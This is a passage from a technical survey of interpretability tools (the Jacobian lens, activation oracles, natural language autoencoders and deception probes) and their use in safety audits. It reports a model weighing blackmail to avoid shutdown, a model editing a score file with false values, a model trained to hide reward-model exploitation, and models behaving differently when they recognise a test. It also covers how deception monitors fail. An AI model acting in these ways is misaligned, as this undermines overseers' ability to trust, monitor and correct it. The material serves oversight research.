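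Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens at first showed ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens fails in early layers because later layers move information from one direction to another as well as adding to it. Suppose the unembedding uses an activation's first number as the score for "cat" and its second as the score for "dog". If a middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 1) and the later layers swap the two numbers, the model will correctly output "cat", but the logit lens will give "dog" at the middle layer.

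The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix and a constant vector that adjust the activation before the unembedding, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, but it also favors predicting that output over showing what the activation contains.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic show the problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red" in the later layers. In the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came from its constant vector, which is the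 same for every input.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's later output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

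J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The first line produces one matrix for each layer ℓ, and the second uses that matrix to read any activation h from the layer. The logit lens is the special case where J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. In the "cat" example, J(ℓ) has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which the unembedding decodes correctly.

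Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" in half the prompts and lowers it equally in the rest, the average effect is zero. The average also includes later positions, because a concept may affect a word several tokens later.

Anthropic published several invited researchers' reviews of the work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One reviewer, Nanda, explains why derivatives work better than the tuned lens's fitted map. A fitted map can use anything that correlates with the output, so it may translate "Mars" into "red". A derivative doesn't make this substitution, because it describes a change too small to trigger the nonlinear steps the model uses to get from "Mars" to "red".

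On the spider prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22–24, earlier than the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens found the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including questions that combine two facts.

### Swapping and decomposing activations

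A token's lens vector at layer ℓ is its row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ). Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation.

To swap two concepts, the researcher puts their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and computes:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺, computes how much of each vector the activation contains, accounting for their overlap. σ then swaps the two amounts. For example, if the vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", the activation (1.3, 0.4) contains 1 of the first and 0.5 of the second. Swapping these amounts gives 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, 0.8). In a real model, the part of the activation outside the span of the two vectors stays the same.

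The third use is sparse decomposition, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it uses a fixed dictionary in which each direction is already labeled with a token. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of activations that such sums can produce, usually with at most 25 lens vectors. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit on the number of lens vectors, their sums could produce almost any activation.

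A lens vector is by definition a probe vector. Swapping and decomposition also treat it as a representation vector, which Yao and colleagues showed requires an extra assumption. Experiments must therefore test whether lens vectors work for changing activations as well as for reading them.

### Naming a concept

In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, to think of something in a category and then name it in one word. When asked for a sport, the model answered "Soccer", and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

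This is largely expected, because lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the model's output. To test whether other parts of the activation could do the same, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They took the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

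The table shows how often swapping along each part, scaled to the same size, put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers.

| Direction of the swap | New concept in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88 |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59 |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5 |

When Gurnee and colleagues also held the relevant lens readings at their normal values, the remainder had no effect. A small part of the concept's representation therefore controls whether the model can name it. The other 93% may still matter for tasks that don't require naming the concept.

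### Silent reasoning

A better test is whether the lens finds concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

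Swapping the vectors for intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the vectors for the answers, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If swapping the concepts changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

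Gurnee and colleagues then split probes for the unspoken concept into a lens component and a remainder in the same way. The lens component held roughly 10–15% of a probe's variance, and swapping along it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping along the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they held the lens readings fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers using it to rebuild the concept along the lens vectors.

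The same swap can affect several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. In the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common when the original concept had a weak lens reading, so the model may have been using directions that the lens doesn't capture.

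The lens can also show the steps of a calculation from layer to layer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" in Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number was 21, then 42 and finally 49. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although neither word appeared in the copied text.

### Tasks that don't depend on lens vectors

Models also use information in ways that these swaps don't affect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, so a concept can appear clearly in the lens even when the model doesn't rely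 on that representation for the task.

An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, the lens showed no character counts, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

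Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the J-space overall by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to say the answer. When they removed vectors over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, while performance on translation, summarisation and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. The model did better on maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep in its activations.

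Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also base some of their labels on the outcome of the experiment, so the division is less informative than it sounds.

They compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, a shared store of limited capacity whose contents are available to many specialised processes. The J-space supports reports, silent reasoning and several uses of one concept, and its capacity also seems limited. About 25 lens vectors are typically active, but only one or two words from a list of unrelated words appear at any single layer. In the invited commentaries, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, find many parallels but note that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. Butlin and colleagues accept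 that some representations have a special role, but see less evidence that these form one connected system or that the model has separate specialised modules for it to serve.

### Safety audits

The lens may help auditors find reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one artificial scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and part of "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

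When Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 responses, and the model refused to blackmail anyone in the other 93%. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. Nanda points out that the intervention may partly work by stopping the model from writing those words, which changes the rest of its reasoning.

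Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

Researchers also tested the J-lens on a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for training, and to hide that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens didn't find them in the trained model. Nanda was impressed, but warned that such training may keep a model's activations focused on the trained topic in a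 way that doesn't happen in ordinary models.

A lens reading can also have several explanations. In these audits, "fake" appeared when a model recognised a staged scenario, when it suspected that its search results were fabricated, and when it was about to invent a software bug. An auditor has to use the context to tell which one applies. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly for suggesting explanations to test.

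Gurnee and colleagues inserted questions about honesty and other principles into partly completed tasks, trained Haiku 4.5 only on its replies, and then tested it without such questions. In one test, the model had to report on a task in which an agent had invented a bug. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, the removal reversed less of the improvement, so these vectors don't explain the whole effect of the training.

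### Limits of the method

Each J-lens vector stands for one token, so the J-lens can't directly show a concept that needs several. For example, it shows "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a "template lens" for whole words, which averages activations from passages that end just before a given word and corrects for how activations vary in general, much like the corrected difference in means. It handled long words almost as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer without the intermediate steps.

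The list of tokens doesn't show how the concepts relate, so "dog", "cat" and "chase" could describe either animal chasing the other. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Either the early layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could name, or they store them in a form that the average derivative misses.

Defining the J-space by its effect on the output and then finding that it supports verbal reports is also somewhat circular. Butlin and colleagues raise a similar objection to the evidence that information in the J-space spreads widely through the model. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But the lens selects directions that affect later output, so these directions could have large effects even if each worked through a separate mechanism. The silent reasoning and Spanish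 experiments are stronger evidence because the definition of the J-space doesn't guarantee their results.

### Replications on open models

Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and on recognising misspelt words, and found a weak effect in the experiment on naming a concept. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. They say this could be due to mistakes in their setup or a less capable model.

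The result for two-step questions was less clear. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors. The replication therefore doesn't rule out the explanation addressed by the timing test in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it.

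Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that represent whole phrases. On puns and other ambiguous text, the lens often showed such tokens meaning "what does this mean". Subtracting their lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise the pun. For instance, the steered model responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. These results are early, and some of the effect may come from the steering disrupting the model in other ways.

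In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent test how long a change to an activation keeps affecting the output. In 128-token texts, the effect of a change in one of Qwen's middle layers was 56% as strong after 96 tokens as after 12. In 4,096-token texts, the figure was 26%, and changes to early layers lasted longer than changes to middle ones. The longer-text results count against the idea that the middle layers are especially good at holding information over long stretches of text, although Elie isn't a specialist and the agent ran the experiments with little supervision.

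## Describing activations in sentences

The Jacobian lens lists separate tokens without showing how they relate. A sentence can show this, and language models are good at writing sentences. Since 2024, researchers have therefore fed a model's activations into a second language model, usually a copy of the first, and had it describe them in ordinary text.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

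The simplest methods need no training. *Patchscopes* (2024) sets out a general procedure, and SelfIE (2024) works similarly. The researcher runs a model on a source prompt and copies the activation at one layer and token position. They then run the model on a target prompt, such as "Describe the following word: x", and replace the activation at "x" with the copied one. The text the model generates next is the description.

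The source and target can differ in prompt, position, layer and model, so the procedure includes several older methods as special cases. The logit lens, for example, amounts to moving an activation from an earlier layer straight to the last one.

The weakness is that the model may receive an activation at a layer that never received anything similar during training. An activation from layer 20 is very different from the vectors the first layers normally receive, so the resulting text can be unreliable or meaningless.

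### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by training the describing model. Barez and colleagues explain that each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes all the text, starting with a control prompt that gives the model under study a known property, for example by telling it to talk like a pirate. The researcher records the studied model's activations on this prompt, then trains a copy of that model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

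Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a broader mix of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the model predicts the tokens just before or after the recorded activations. The resulting "oracle" receives a prompt with a question and one placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

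h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers all have a similar influence.

They tested the oracles on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for patching without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

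These scores are low, but the answers never appeared in the prompts. This matters because an oracle can often succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the original text from the activations and answering from that. A person could get the same information by reading the prompt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pushed to be specific. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in an earlier safety test were too generic to check.

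Some of these problems may come from the training recipe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversation data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection, though the expected improvement is only partial. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned oracle can also have blind spots for particular concepts, even when the activation contains them.

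A more basic limit is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. They know what a control prompt asked for, but not whether a model suspects that a user is lying, so the oracle has to generalise from questions about text to questions about reasoning. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model inferred that the user speaks Russian, the oracle can answer yes just because that is plausible.

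### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in text without needing questions or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction of the activation from this text alone. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a linear map that turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

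The loss is the average squared error over activations h and descriptions z:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstruction from description z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first. They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

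Training has two stages. The first uses summaries, because plain copies of the model initially produce nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

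The second stage trains both models on the reconstruction error:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the training program measures its distance from the original.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely.
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

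A penalty keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to those it learned from the summaries. Without the first stage, some early runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as also using a pair of models, trained first with supervision and then with reinforcement learning on reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far. "Cycle-consistent" refers to the round trip from activation to text and back, much like checking a translation by translating it back.

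### Accuracy of the descriptions

Reconstruction could improve without the descriptions becoming more informative to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether another model could use the descriptions to recover facts already known about the input text or the model's behaviour. Scores rose during training on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for tracking training but don't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

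The two models might also develop a private code, in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a reader would miss. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Condensing the passages to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed content.

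False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often contain details that aren't in the original text, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly constant during training. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by other means.

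Researchers used descriptions of activations to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, and before the user mentioned vodka. The model still switched when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found supporting examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

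### Steering with an edited description

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to turn an edited description into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which the model normally used to complete the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then computed:

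Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Adding this vector at the line break stopped the model from using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

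The vector could have made the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

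### Unspoken awareness of being tested

NLAs may also show that a model recognises a test that its output doesn't mention. In a blackmail scenario like the one in the Jacobian lens experiments, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and didn't mention a test, but one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under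 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

There is no direct way to check whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering with a vector for being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

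The percentages depend heavily on the counting method. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. They argue that this state could represent artificial prompts or the usual format of a benchmark, and would then respond to the same changes. The results do support a weaker claim, still useful to developers, that Opus 4.6 distinguishes many tests from ordinary use without stating this in its output.

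### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that, like the model in the Jacobian lens audit, secretly exploits biases in reward models. The model had learned about these biases from a fictional study in its training data. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

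The sparse autoencoder found individual biases but no latent for exploiting reward models in general. The NLA sometimes named the fictional study. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study from the same training. Some details may therefore have come from its own knowledge rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the secret, but it makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs read activations accurately.

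The advantage also depended on the setting. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the fictional study, searching alone worked well and the NLA didn't help.

### What reconstruction can and can't check

The main objection to NLAs is that a description can lead to a good reconstruction without being true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the word list. If so, the score would stay the same if the second claim were removed, or replaced with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class. Training rewards text that identifies the activation, whether or not the text correctly explains what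 the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that the reconstruction depends on whether the statements are true. But deleting false statements related to the topic also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a statement is to the text's subject, whether or not it is true. All the deleted statements were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't test statements about the model's plans or beliefs.

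An intervention can test such a statement if the statement predicts a change in behaviour, as in the rhyme experiment, but several interpretations may predict the same change. For example, the vector made from "penalty" might change a belief about rewards or act like an extra instruction in the prompt. Šekrst and Geld add that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow when confirmation is most needed. Researchers know the hidden motive of a model they trained to have one, but not that of a model in ordinary use.

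### Tests with known answers

Models with secret words provide a cleaner test, because researchers know the word and it doesn't appear in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, and got three different answers from one unchanged verbaliser. Text inversion can't explain this, since the text was identical. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the versions with secret words. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most versions.

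In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested less artificial cases with Qwen3-8B. (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.) They asked the model to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information the model can't readily report. However, the verbaliser was trained on summaries by a stronger model, which could have taught it to spell out this kind of information, and some of the gain may come from that.

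Every score rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, but the scores for historical period and for methods of solving maths problems later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Details useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser learns to replace them with others.

Another test used wrong multiple-choice answers, some of which the model gave only because of a misleading hint. Descriptions became no more useful for identifying those cases after the first 100 rounds, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help.

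Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements by adding a reward for accuracy, with another model checking each description against the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a final 50 rounds of training improved accuracy while causing much less vagueness.

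An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. They therefore tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description covers many tokens, but this can hide information. A secret word became harder to find as the averaging window grew, because it was readable mainly at the start of the model's reply. When Qwen had made up a fact and signs of this ran through the whole invented passage, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage.

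The strongest reason for scepticism comes from a study of ordinary behaviour in models without implanted secrets. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses and measured whether specific edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

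An AI agent then had to predict the effect of such edits. In both models tested, its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than when it only read the conversation. The tools changed the agent's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

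## Probes as monitors for deception, reward hacking and misuse

A safety monitor only has to give each request or response a score that is high when something is wrong, without describing activations in words. Developers want such monitors to detect models that deceive their users, models that cheat on their tasks (reward hacking), and people who use models to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks. A linear probe can produce the score with very little computation, but it often performs much worse on text unlike its training data.

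### Turning a probe into a detector

The training examples should differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known recipe for training a deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They give a model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens, so a training text might end at "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the statement is true. A logistic regression is then trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

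The probe gives every token a score, and the detector has to combine, or pool, these into one number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several ways to do this, including:

- the mean of all the scores
- the maximum score
- an attention-weighted average, where the probe learns which tokens should count most
- the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average over any short run of tokens, such as ten in a row

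Suppose the ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score −1. The mean score is −0.4 in a 100-token prompt but −0.9994 in a 100,000-token prompt, where the request barely affects it. The highest rolling mean over ten tokens is 5 in both. However, longer harmless texts have more chances to produce a high maximum. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold at random, a text of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

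Researchers usually set the threshold by running the detector on harmless examples and picking the score that only a fixed share of them, such as 1%, exceed. This share is the false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector catches at that threshold.

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. A second language model used as a monitor would have to read the whole text, which could double the cost of running the system if the two models are similar in size. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

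### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC does not account for how rare the bad cases are. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide realistic numbers for an example in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as faulty tools, and a judge model checked whether the agents' reports misled the user. They ran transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations.

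The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive.

| False-alarm rate (%) | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 999 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0 |

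In general, if a share r of responses is deceptive, T is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = rT ÷ (rT + (1 − r)F)

At the threshold that gives a 2% false-alarm rate, 97% of alarms would be correct if half the responses were deceptive, but only 2.8% would be correct if one in 1,000 were. For half the alarms to be correct at the one-in-1,000 rate, with the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

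The example also makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn, and a run in their benchmark averages 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would trigger a false alarm in about 28% of honest runs.

### Strategic deception and Liars' Bench

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) or deceived someone in a role-play. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as these. Its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate also appeared to be at least 96%, until Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a mistake in the released code. The code averaged the probe's token scores to score each response, but set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With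 the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the responses.

Probe scores also depend on the type of test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained similar probes and tested them on two of the same datasets. The best probe scored 0.992 on the dataset where the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. No probe scored above 0.706 on the role-play data, where the answers themselves differed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored 0.964 on the role-play data with Llama-3.3-70B, and model size may explain the gap. The 0.992 is less useful than it looks, because anyone who can read the prompt could find the instruction to deceive.

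Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which covers six kinds of situations in which models lie. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many of them. In a follow-up, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on simple, direct lies and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The last column is for a probe that was trained on the same kind of lie and reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether its response was deceptive.

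| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making false claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe ranked the honest response as more deceptive in 87% of pairs. Reversing its scores would make it a good detector, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples of this kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and denials made under safety pressure in opposite ways. The probe may instead be responding to another difference between the answers, such as cautious wording. More complex probes and sparse autoencoder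 features didn't solve the problem.

### One probe or many

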